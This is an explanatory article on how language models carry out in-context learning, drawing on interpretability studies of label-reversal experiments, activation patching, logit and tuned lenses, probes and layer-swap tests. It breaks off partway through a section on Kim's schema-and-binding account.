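# How in-context learning turns intermediate representations into final answers

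## Few-shot prompts and the idea of a causal pathway

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that examples in its prompt specify, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed). The examples can be as plain as a list of sentences under two made-up labels:

```
The hotel room smelled of damp -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
My train was three hours late -> bar
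The bread came out warm and soft -> foo
The neighbours brought us a cake ->
```

With enough lines like these, a model with three or four billion parameters will usually continue the last one with "foo". Each complete line is a demonstration, with an input and its label, and the unfinished line is the query. "Foo" is the label for pleasant sentences and "bar" is the label for unpleasant ones. Ordinary text doesn't pair the words that way, so the model has to get the pairing from the prompt.

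*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses prompts of this kind and, as is typical of the field, leaves out instructions, long-form tasks and choices among many classes. To trace how a model gets from the demonstrations to "foo", researchers have to read and overwrite its internal states repeatedly, so in practice they use open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and short tasks with one-word answers. Their findings may not carry over to a large commercial system working through a long document.

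### From tokens to an answer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

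A layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. For a head at position *i*, three learned matrices turn residual-stream vectors into a query vector *q*, key vectors *k* and value vectors *v*. The head then computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights *a* are positive and sum to one. In words, the match between query and key vectors fixes where the head takes information from, and the value vectors fix what it brings back. (The vocabulary is unlucky. Every position has query vectors, and they are a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt.) The other part of the layer, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. Qwen3-4B, one of the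 models in Gao and Gao's study, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so more than a thousand heads in all.

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to *i*, so the first "bar" in the prompt can carry information about the damp hotel room but not about the cake. Only the final token can carry information about the entire prompt, which is why many experiments focus on it.

After the last layer, an output layer multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative, is a convenient summary of the result. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives "foo" about seven times the probability of "bar".

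*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and "Ms" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token's identity one position forward, so the representation at "Okafor" also records that "Ms" came before it. The induction head matches the current "Ms" to that record and copies "Okafor". The rule works for any A and B, and Olsson and colleagues identified such heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

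The literal rule fails on the cake sentence. The final token is an arrow, and arrows came before "foo" and "bar" equally often, so copying what followed an arrow can't decide between the two words. Olsson and colleagues suggested a looser version in which A only has to resemble its earlier counterpart. If the head matches on "an arrow after a pleasant sentence", it copies "foo". Their evidence that such heads account for most in-context learning was strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but largely correlational in big ones. They also measured something broader than labelling, namely how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

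### What happens when the labels are wrong

The idea of a separate internal answer draws heavily on a puzzling result from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they replaced the labels in their demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered performance more. Drawing the example inputs from an unrelated body of text reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in several set-ups, and using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly convey the set of possible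 labels, the kind of text and the format.

This looks strange because a conventional classifier trained on random labels would be useless. However, the labels in these datasets were mostly meaningful words, so a model can connect a cheerful sentence with "positive" without any demonstration. In a two-class task, random labelling also leaves about half the pairs correct. If the labels were "foo" and "bar", assigned at random, the model would have no basis for an answer.

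The result also now looks somewhat weaker. Min and colleagues themselves reported that one model, GPT-J, scored nearly 10 points lower on classification when every label was wrong. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels clearly hurt performance on almost every dataset when demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the query. Reversed labels are even more harmful, and usually made performance significantly worse in the experiments of *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023).

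Reversing the labels is the more telling test because it sets the demonstrations against the meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive example "negative" and vice versa, then scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should therefore score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed and that of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. When Wei and colleagues instead used "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but scored well above it at 540 billion.

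Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) had a mixed effect. It improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6% on arbitrary labels, but no tuned model scored below chance on reversed labels, where untuned PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

Size is probably not the whole explanation. Gao and Gao repeated the reversal in one model family, Qwen3, and measured the margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations called for. It was -0.03 nats at 0.6 billion parameters, +0.14 at 1.7 billion, +0.35 at 4 billion and +1.05 at 8 billion. The margin grew with size, consistent with the 2023 result, but the 8-billion-parameter model followed the reversed labels and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is loose. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of about 1.3 billion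 parameters, including some that use a running summary of the text instead of attention, also learned reversed labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text supplied.

### A variable between the prompt and the answer

Both findings make sense if a model first works out whether the sentence is pleasant and then picks the word for it. Random labels would then disturb only the choice of word, and reversed labels would reverse it. But accuracy figures can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the model forms no internal answer, and the meaning of the label words competes with the pairings in the prompt to determine the output.

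A causal pathway, in the simplest case, runs from an input to an intermediate variable and from there to an output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, uses the word "mediator" for the variable in the middle. Write *d* for the demonstrations, *s* for the new sentence and *y* for the label that comes out. The proposal is that

$$z = g(d, s), \qquad y = h(z, d)$$

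where *z* is either "pleasant" or "unpleasant". The demonstrations appear in *h* as well, since only they establish that pleasant sentences get "foo".

If this is right, changing only *z* must change the answer in the way that *h* determines. With the cake sentence in the prompt, setting *z* to "unpleasant" should produce "bar". In a second prompt with the two labels swapped throughout, the same change to *z* should produce "foo". It isn't enough for the answer to change, because crude damage to a network will also change it.

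Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed the general theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction*. A simple causal model faithfully describes a network when matching interventions on the two give matching outputs. The match can be partial. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers can score a description by the share of interventions on which the simple model and the network agree, with 100% for an exact abstraction. If a description scores 80%, researchers can still disagree about how to interpret the other 20% and whether another description would score as well.

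Talk of a pathway tends to bundle together three claims that can come apart:

- **The variable exists.** Some internal state differs between pleasant and unpleasant sentences, and the answer depends on it.
- **It does not depend on the label words.** The state for "pleasant" is the same whether the prompt uses "foo" and "bar" or "cat" and "dog". A state that encodes "the next word is foo" would fail here, even though changing it changes the answer. Something like that state has to exist near the last layer, because the output layer needs it.
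- **It sits in identifiable layers.** The state forms in one range of layers and its conversion into a word happens in a later range. A variable could be real and independent of the label words and still build up gradually across most of the network, with no boundary to find.

### Four descriptions of the mechanism

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that the model has an inference stage, which produces a representation of the answer (here, "pleasant"), followed by a verbalization stage, which maps that representation to whichever label words the prompt uses. They endorse all three claims above.

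Alternatively, the model might condense the demonstrations into something like an instruction ("label by pleasantness, using foo and bar"), which later layers apply to the query. Researchers explore this idea with function vectors, which they build from activations on few-shot prompts and add to other prompts. Unlike an answer representation, an instruction would be the same for the cake and the damp hotel room.

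Gao and Gao describe a lookup in which each label token in the demonstrations comes to hold both the label itself and the class of the sentence before it. At the final token, attention heads match the class of the new sentence against the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels. On this account, the model represents "pleasant" but uses it to find matching demonstrations. "Foo" is copied from earlier lines, so no stage has to translate an answer into a word.

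The remaining candidate does not rely on a single decisive location. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, argue that the output tokens of the demonstrations jointly encode a template for the form of the answer, such as one word, or one word twice. Overwriting the state at a single label token should then have no effect, while overwriting all of them at once should change the model's output. Many of their tasks are operations like capitalising or repeating a word, where the form of the output largely determines the answer. It is less obvious how a template would determine which of two labels to output when both are one short word.

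These descriptions overlap. A lookup needs the class of the new sentence, which an inference stage could supply. The attention heads at the final token could assemble an instruction from many label tokens. So part of the disagreement is about which state is at which position and layer, and researchers can check that directly.

### Changing and reading internal states

The most direct check is activation patching, also called interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. Suppose one prompt ends with the cake sentence and the other with a complaint about cold soup. The researcher runs both prompts and saves the states, then runs the soup prompt again, replacing one state, such as the final token's vector at layer 20, with the one from the cake run. If the answer changes from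 "bar" to "foo", that vector carried enough of the difference between the prompts to cause the change.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. A researcher might replace one head's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and record how far the margin for "foo" falls. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn that replacing an output with zero can put the network in states that never occur in normal use. They add that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, so removing a head can have little effect even if the head matters in the intact model.

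In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, such as the average state after pleasant sentences minus the average after unpleasant ones, and checks whether this shifts the soup prompt's margin towards "foo". A large enough addition in any direction will disrupt the model's output, so Gao and Gao match its size to the difference the model shows between paired prompts. They also compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

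A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's saved states, for instance the final token's vector from each of several hundred pleasant and unpleasant sentences, and then tests on new sentences. It does not change the model. High accuracy means the state contains the distinction but, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, gives no evidence that the model uses it. A probe could recover "pleasant" almost perfectly from a layer even if that information had no effect on whether the model answers "foo".

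## Reading the answer from intermediate layers

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can take the final token's vector from the middle of the network and pass it through the output layer early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this trick in 2020 under the name logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, then

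$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output layer. With the cake prompt, one would compare the scores of "foo" and "bar" after each layer and note where "foo" begins to score higher.

The formula leaves out everything the later layers would have added. This is a problem if they add much the same thing for every prompt, because training fitted the output layer to vectors that include it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the lens's average prediction with the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token at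 more than half the layers was often just the input token. So a lead for "foo" at layer 12 might come from a constant bias in the lens. Comparing the cake prompt with the soup prompt is safer, since such a bias cancels out.

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average contribution of later layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ allows for layers that encode the same feature in different directions. Belrose and colleagues fitted both on ordinary text to bring the corrected prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They never used the correct answers to any task, so the lens is unlikely to learn things that the model hasn't. The correction reduced the bias considerably, and directions that strongly affected the tuned lens's output tended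 to affect the model's output too.

However, both lenses score words, so if a middle layer encodes "pleasant" and only a later layer turns it into "foo", both may show nothing at the middle layer.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe can look for the class directly. One of the simplest kinds averages the training states of each class and assigns a new state to the nearest average, or centroid:

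$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

Suppose each state had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two pleasant sentences give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two unpleasant ones give (0, 3) and (2, 5), so the centroids are (4, 2) and (1, 4). If the cake sentence gives (3, 2), it is 1 unit from the pleasant centroid and about 2.8 from the unpleasant one, so the probe classifies the sentence as pleasant. The dividing line runs halfway between the centroids, and the only direction that matters is the difference between them, as in steering.

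More flexible probes can do well for the wrong reason, by learning the task from their own training labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's states can't encode an arbitrary label as such, so a probe that succeeds has memorised which word goes with which label. If it scores far higher on the real task than on the arbitrary one, the credit belongs mostly to the states. (Whole sentences need some adaptation, because a new sentence has no arbitrary label to remember. One could assign the labels by first word.)

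Even with control tasks, a probe may detect information that the model never uses. The state after the cake sentence probably encodes that the sentence is about food and in the past tense, since both facts help predict ordinary text, but neither is relevant to "foo".

### What the token before the label encodes

In a few-shot prompt, the same token usually comes right before each label, such as the arrow in the cake prompt. This token also ends the prompt, right after the query. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024), which uses a colon as this token, examines whether the token's state encodes the sentence before it. The experiments use Llama 3 (8B and 70B parameters) and Falcon (7B and 40B) on six sentence-classification datasets, usually with four demonstrations.

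Their first measure, kernel alignment, needs no labels. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 nearest neighbours according to the language model's states, and the 64 nearest according to BGE M3, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Kernel alignment is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. By chance it would be 64/512, or 0.125. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, alignment at the colon rose over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers and then stayed high. It was also higher with more demonstrations, so the state depends on the demonstrations as well as the sentence. Label tokens had high alignment even before the first layer, but this was an artefact, because identical label words have identical starting vectors and sentences with the same label tend to resemble each other.

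Cho and colleagues then trained centroid probes on 256 labelled examples, and accuracy at the colon followed a similar curve. They also compared two ways of getting an answer out of Llama 3 70B, at layer 34 and at the end of the network:

| State taken from | Model's output layer | Centroid probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 34 | 49.29% | 84.27% |
| Last layer | 66.19% | 83.24% |

The probe has an unfair advantage over the model because it learned from 256 labelled sentences, while the model had four demonstrations. At layer 34, the class was easy to read with a probe, but the output layer often failed to give the right word. Over the remaining 46 layers, the output layer's accuracy rose by 17 points and the probe's didn't improve. Cho and colleagues conclude that early layers do the classification and later layers put the result into words, by copying text information into the demonstrations'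 label tokens and retrieving it for the query.

That resembles an inference stage followed by a verbalization stage. However, encoding sentiment and topic is useful to a model whether or not the text contains a task. The probe at layer 34 might be decoding a general description of the sentence, before the model has used the demonstrations to select the relevant part.

Some causal evidence suggests that the encoding matters. When Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the query's text to its colon in the first quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, accuracy fell by 13.87 points from 68.55%. Blocking it in every layer lowered accuracy by 28.38 points, while cutting the same number of random connections lowered it by about half a point. A large fall is almost inevitable when every layer is blocked, because the final token then has hardly any way to receive information from the query's text. The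 early-layer result is more informative because it traces about half of the drop to those layers, although later layers also account for much of it.

Cho and colleagues found that a sentence's encoding depends partly on its position in the prompt, which is a flaw because the same sentence should ideally produce the same state anywhere. Two states were more alike when a similar number of demonstrations preceded them, whether they encoded the same sentence or different ones. They suggest that this is why demonstrations near the query have more influence on the answer, since a head that attends to similar states will partly attend to nearby ones. They trace the effect to early heads that attend to separators such as colons and line breaks, which would give each token a rough count of the demonstrations before it. Removing the separators and the field names together reduced accuracy on a two-class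 sentiment dataset from 91.60% to 50.98%, about the level of guessing.

### Probes that transfer between label words

An answer representation should not depend on which label words the prompt uses. Tao and colleagues tested this in an appendix with Gemma-7B on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the final token's state at each layer, using only prompts with "true" and "false" as labels. They then applied the probes to prompts with other label words, such as "cat" and "dog".

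On new "true"/"false" prompts, the probe's accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer. On prompts with other label words, it was high in layers 15 to 20 and fell to chance in the last eight layers. A probe that detected "the next word is true" would be unlikely to work on a "cat"/"dog" prompt, so the middle layers seem to encode the relation between the sentences in a form that doesn't depend on the label words. The drop in the last eight layers is expected because they are so close to the output layer.

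Tao and colleagues treated this as a pilot study. It suggested that a state from one prompt might work in another if they swapped the two prompts' states at around layers 18 to 20, before the label words become dominant. They looked for the boundary between their two stages in those layers. The result also fits Gao and Gao's lookup, which likewise requires the class of the new sentence.

### Misleading demonstrations

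In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the logit lens to 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, comparing prompts with correct and incorrect demonstrations. For the incorrect demonstrations, they rotated the labels among the classes, so that every demonstration of a class had the same wrong label. The two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy in early layers, but their accuracies diverged at what they call a critical layer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

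After the layer where accuracy with correct and incorrect demonstrations splits, accuracy with incorrect ones got worse. With incorrect demonstrations, the full GPT-J model averaged 37.42%, but it averaged 47.72% when Halawi and colleagues removed everything after layer 16. Removing only the late attention heads worked almost as well (47.58%), while removing only the late MLPs had little effect (37.97%). They also identified heads that attend to earlier inputs' labels of the same class and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations.

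Stopping early improved GPT-J much more than the two other models with reported figures. GPT2-XL rose from 41.97% to 44.63% and GPT-NeoX from 45.19% to 46.06%, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model computes the right answer, but its late layers override it by copying the wrong labels in the prompt. By the standard of Wei and colleagues' reversed-label tests, however, a model that gives the demonstrated label has learned successfully from its context. On this reading, the middle layers favour "positive" because that is the usual word for a positive review, and the late layers apply the prompt's mapping. *Overthinking the Truth* counts this as a mistake because it measured accuracy against the original labels.

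*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports the second reading with a cleaner task, off-by-one addition, in which the demonstrations show sums such as 1 + 1 = 3. Models first do ordinary addition, then induce the second step, adding one, from the result. They use the ordinary sum to produce the final answer rather than suppressing it. The study draws an explicit parallel with false demonstrations and finds two further groups of heads that help to process them.

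Later work has found a similar pattern in newer models, with some complications. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) finds, using both the logit lens and patching, that middle layers of Pythia and Llama models build the correct answer and upper layers override it. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models tasks that require inferring a rule, but corrupted the rule in one demonstration. Using probes and the logit lens, they found both the correct and the incorrect rule in intermediate layers, and a confident prediction only in late ones. So middle layers don't always hold a single answer that later layers replace. In the same study, masking a small number of heads improved performance by more than 10%.

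*When Context Misleads* (2026) points to MLP neurons, which hardly mattered in GPT-J. In Qwen3-4B Base, the neurons that most favoured the misleading answer were concentrated in the last three layers, 33 to 35. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, so it could not have found a mechanism in earlier layers. Replacing activations shifted the margin towards the real answer on 209 held-out groups of examples.

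### A map that may be a by-product

A model's intermediate state can change systematically during in-context learning and look exactly like an understanding of the task, yet contribute little to the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened in the case of graphs.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, in which each word was next to the one before, and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words. They also averaged the state of each word over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation (the first two principal components). After enough context, the plot looked like the grid. To put a number on this, they used the Dirichlet energy

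$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, which led Park and colleagues to suggest that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Induction heads can solve the task without a map, because any word that followed the current word earlier in the walk is one of its neighbours. The map could come from previous-token heads, the earlier heads that induction heads rely on. In a random walk, these heads mix each word's state with those of its neighbours. Arditi assigned random vectors to the 16 words, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors,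 and got a recognisable grid after one round.

The ablations set the output of selected heads to zero. Accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% without the top four induction heads, and to 40% without the top 32. Removing just the top two previous-token heads reduced it to below 60%, and removing the top 32 reduced it to about 30%. With 32 random heads removed instead, it stayed near 85%. In the plots, the grid was still there without the 32 induction heads, although the model had lost more than half its accuracy, so the map can't be sufficient for the task. The grid broke up without the 32 previous-token heads.

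Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads operate from the start of the walk, so simple mixing should produce the grid much sooner. The toy model also adds neighbours' vectors unchanged, which a real attention head can't do.

The map seems to have some causal role. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the last word's state along the two main directions to match a different word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. Jack Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the map, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads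 reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, where chance is 18.8%.

Neither test is fully conclusive, because induction heads rely on information about the current word and the one before it. The directions in the map differ from word to word, so they carry some of this information. Altering them might simply make an induction head look up the wrong word, and deleting them might make the records it searches harder to tell apart.

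Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. They patched the final token's state from a walk on a grid into a walk on a ring that ended at the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid walk, so an induction head could have copied the right words into the state before the patch. Their steering result is harder to explain by copying alone. A general grid-minus-ring direction, computed from other walks, recovered 45% of the difference between the two graphs, while directions from random vectors or shuffled labels recovered almost none. However, normalised energy, one of their supporting measurements, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 with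 more context, when a better map should have lowered it.

If models had a usable map, they should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that the models' states came to match the graph as the context grew, but that the models often couldn't use those states flexibly. The most likely explanation is that the map is mostly a side effect of copying, and that some of the information in it helps the model copy.

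### Training a probe on what a patch does

A probe trained on the effects of patching can connect what a state contains with what it does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained such a probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They studied reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, rather than demonstrations.

One study ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. It then took the model's state at each token of the reasoning and patched it into the last position of the answer-only prompt. If the model now answered correctly, the state was labelled "recovering", and otherwise "failed". A linear probe was trained to predict the label from the state alone. The study tested the probe only on questions absent from its training set, because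 states from the same piece of reasoning are so similar that having them in both sets would have inflated the score.

Only 17% of the states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a probe that always predicted failure would have had high accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead report the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks, although Qwen's probe scored only 0.52 on one causal-judgement task. Probes trained on one task and tested on another also beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings, but their average scores were lower, at 0.62 to 0.71 depending on the model and on whether the two tasks involved the same type of reasoning.

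## Swapping the final token's state between prompts

After their pilot study with probes, Tao and colleagues swapped the final token's state between prompts with different label words. The swap tests their three hypotheses together: that inference comes before verbalization, that the inference stage is the same whatever the label words, and that each stage has its own range of layers. If all three hold, copying the state from one prompt into another just after the inference layers should carry the first prompt's answer over, and the later layers should express it with the second prompt's label word.

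Take two prompts that both ask whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the source prompt, the demonstrations use "true" when it follows and "false" when it doesn't. The receiving prompt uses "cat" and "dog" for the same two answers. They end like this:

```
source:     Mara sold her bicycle in May. Mara once owned a bicycle. ->
receiving:  The museum closes on Mondays. The museum opens every day. ->
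```

Without intervention, the model completes the source prompt with "true" and the receiving prompt with "dog". The researcher then patches the final token's vector from the source run into the receiving run at one layer, leaving the other positions unchanged.

Let $r_\ell(d, s)$ be the final token's vector after layer $\ell$, for demonstrations *d* and query *s*, and mark the receiving prompt with a prime. The swap is

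$$r_\ell(d', s') \leftarrow r_\ell(d, s)$$

In terms of the functions *g* and *h* from the first section, the source prompt's answer *z* is "follows" and the receiving prompt's answer *z′* is "does not follow". The patched run could then plausibly end in any of three ways:

$$h(z', d') = \text{dog}, \qquad h(z, d') = \text{cat}, \qquad h(z, d) = \text{true}$$

The output "cat" is informative because neither prompt produces it by itself. The source prompt doesn't contain the word, so it can't have come from the vector, and the answer to the receiving prompt's own query is "dog". To output "cat", the model has to combine the source prompt's answer with the receiving prompt's label words.

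This is also why the two prompts need test items with opposite answers. If both ended with Mara's bicycle, both runs would arrive at "follows" and the receiving prompt would give "cat" with or without the patch. Using a different item also makes the test harder, because in every layer after the patch the final token can still attend to the museum sentences, which are evidence against the patched answer.

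Tao and colleagues ran the experiment on Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. In three of their datasets (MultiNLI, RTE and ANLI), the task is to judge whether one text follows from another. IMDb contains positive and negative film reviews, and AGNews contains news stories sorted into four topics. They used 300 test items per dataset, except RTE, which has only 277, and ran everything three times. They concentrated on settings where the model's normal accuracy was above 0.7, although a few fell short. This restriction makes sense because a model that can't do the task has no answer to transfer.

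Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of patched runs that give the source prompt's answer in the receiving prompt's words:

$$\text{flip rate}(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of patched runs that output } h(z, d')}{\text{number of patched runs}}$$

A flip rate of 100% is unrealistic for a model that is right 80% of the time on each prompt. The swapped state will sometimes carry the wrong answer, and the model will sometimes output the wrong word for a correct one.

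### What happens at each layer

Gemma-7B has 28 layers, and the outcome of the swap depends heavily on which one the researcher patches.

| Layer of the patch in Gemma-7B | Typical output | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "dog" | The receiving prompt's own answer |
| Layers 18 to 20 | "cat", with flip rates of about 70% or more | The source's answer in the receiving prompt's words |
| Later layers | "true" | The source prompt's own output |

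Early patches probably do nothing because the final token's state doesn't contain the answer yet. Later attention heads still bring in information from the museum sentences, so the output doesn't change. After layer 20, the vector increasingly contains the source prompt's word, which the output layer decodes directly, so a late swap transfers the output. Tao and colleagues left out the last layer because a swap there replaces the model's output by construction.

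The hypotheses predict the middle band, which coincides with the layers where the probes transferred between label words. The other three models also had such a band, though its layers varied by model.

A patch that only destroyed the original answer, "dog", and left the rest of the run intact would still produce "cat" about half the time, because there are two possible labels. The 70% flip rate should therefore be compared with 50% rather than zero. It is clearly higher, but the order of the outcomes is better evidence that the patch does more than damage the model. There is no particular reason for a general disruption to have no effect in early layers, produce "cat" in a narrow band and then produce "true".

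AGNews is a stricter test because it has four possible labels. If the receiving prompt's story is about business and the source prompt's is about sport, a patch that merely suppressed "business" would leave three other labels, and only "sport" would count as a flip. The results on AGNews were less regular than on the other datasets, and some outputs fell under "other tokens" instead of the labels the hypotheses predict.

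At least two explanations for this don't cast doubt on the transfer. A prompt of a given length has fewer demonstrations per label when there are four labels, so the model learns less reliably which arbitrary word goes with which topic. Topics also have natural names. A state that encodes "sport" may raise the probability of words like "football", which could outrank the arbitrary label if the later layers don't complete the mapping to it. But it's also possible that the two-class results make the transfer look cleaner than it is, because when a model has only two words to choose from, many different changes to its state will look like the same flip.

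### Does the patch carry an answer or a sentence?

The final token's vector at layer 19 contains more than an answer. It probably also encodes what the sentences were about and how they relate to each other. So the later layers might use the information about Mara and her bicycle to compute that the second sentence follows, and then output "cat". In that case, the patch would have transferred the information needed to find the answer, and the receiving run would have computed the answer again.

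The layer results give some reason to doubt this. Cho and colleagues found that much of the query's text reaches the final token in roughly the first quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers. If Gemma-7B works similarly, a patch at layer 10 would already carry a description of the source sentences, with 18 layers left to solve the task. Yet early patches have no effect. This isn't conclusive, because over those 18 layers, information from the museum sentences could also overwrite the patched information.

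A proper control has to change the task in the receiving prompt, so that its later layers no longer have demonstrations of the original problem. If the model still outputs the patched answer, re-solving becomes less likely. Tao and colleagues ran a control with reconstructed tasks, and the effect was weaker and less consistent than when they only changed the label words. Re-solving may have contributed to the original flips, or the changed task may create a bigger mismatch between the patched vector and the rest of the prompt, making the vector less useful to the later layers. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, so the question of re-solving is still partly open.

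The flips also fit Gao and Gao's lookup account, because heads that matched a patched "follows" against the receiving prompt's demonstrations would copy "cat". The lookup could even be the verbalization stage, in which case Tao and colleagues found where it starts but didn't explain how it works. The state at layers 18 to 20 would then be a search key for finding demonstrations, and calling it "the answer" would be a slight overstatement.

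As Tao and colleagues point out, the method is also limited to scoring the first token the model generates, so the labels must start with different tokens. A pair like "sunrise" and "sunset" won't work if the model splits both into "sun" and an ending. More generally, a first-token score can't evaluate answers that take a phrase or a paragraph.

### Kim's schema and binding

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, divides in-context learning differently, into schema and binding. The schema is the type of task, such as "give this person's sport". A binding is a particular pairing from the demonstrations, such as Tim with basketball. Kim studied eight transformers from seven families and Mamba, which has no attention. The nine models range from 370 million to 13 billion parameters.

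To move the schema, Kim replaced the output of an MLP at the final token, usually at between 75% and 92% of the model's depth. The rest of the residual stream stayed as it was. In one comparison the replacement came from a prompt with the same type of task, and in another from a prompt with a different type. The score compares the effect of the patch with the effect of the demonstrations:

$$\text{preservation} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}{P_{\text{ICL}} - P_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

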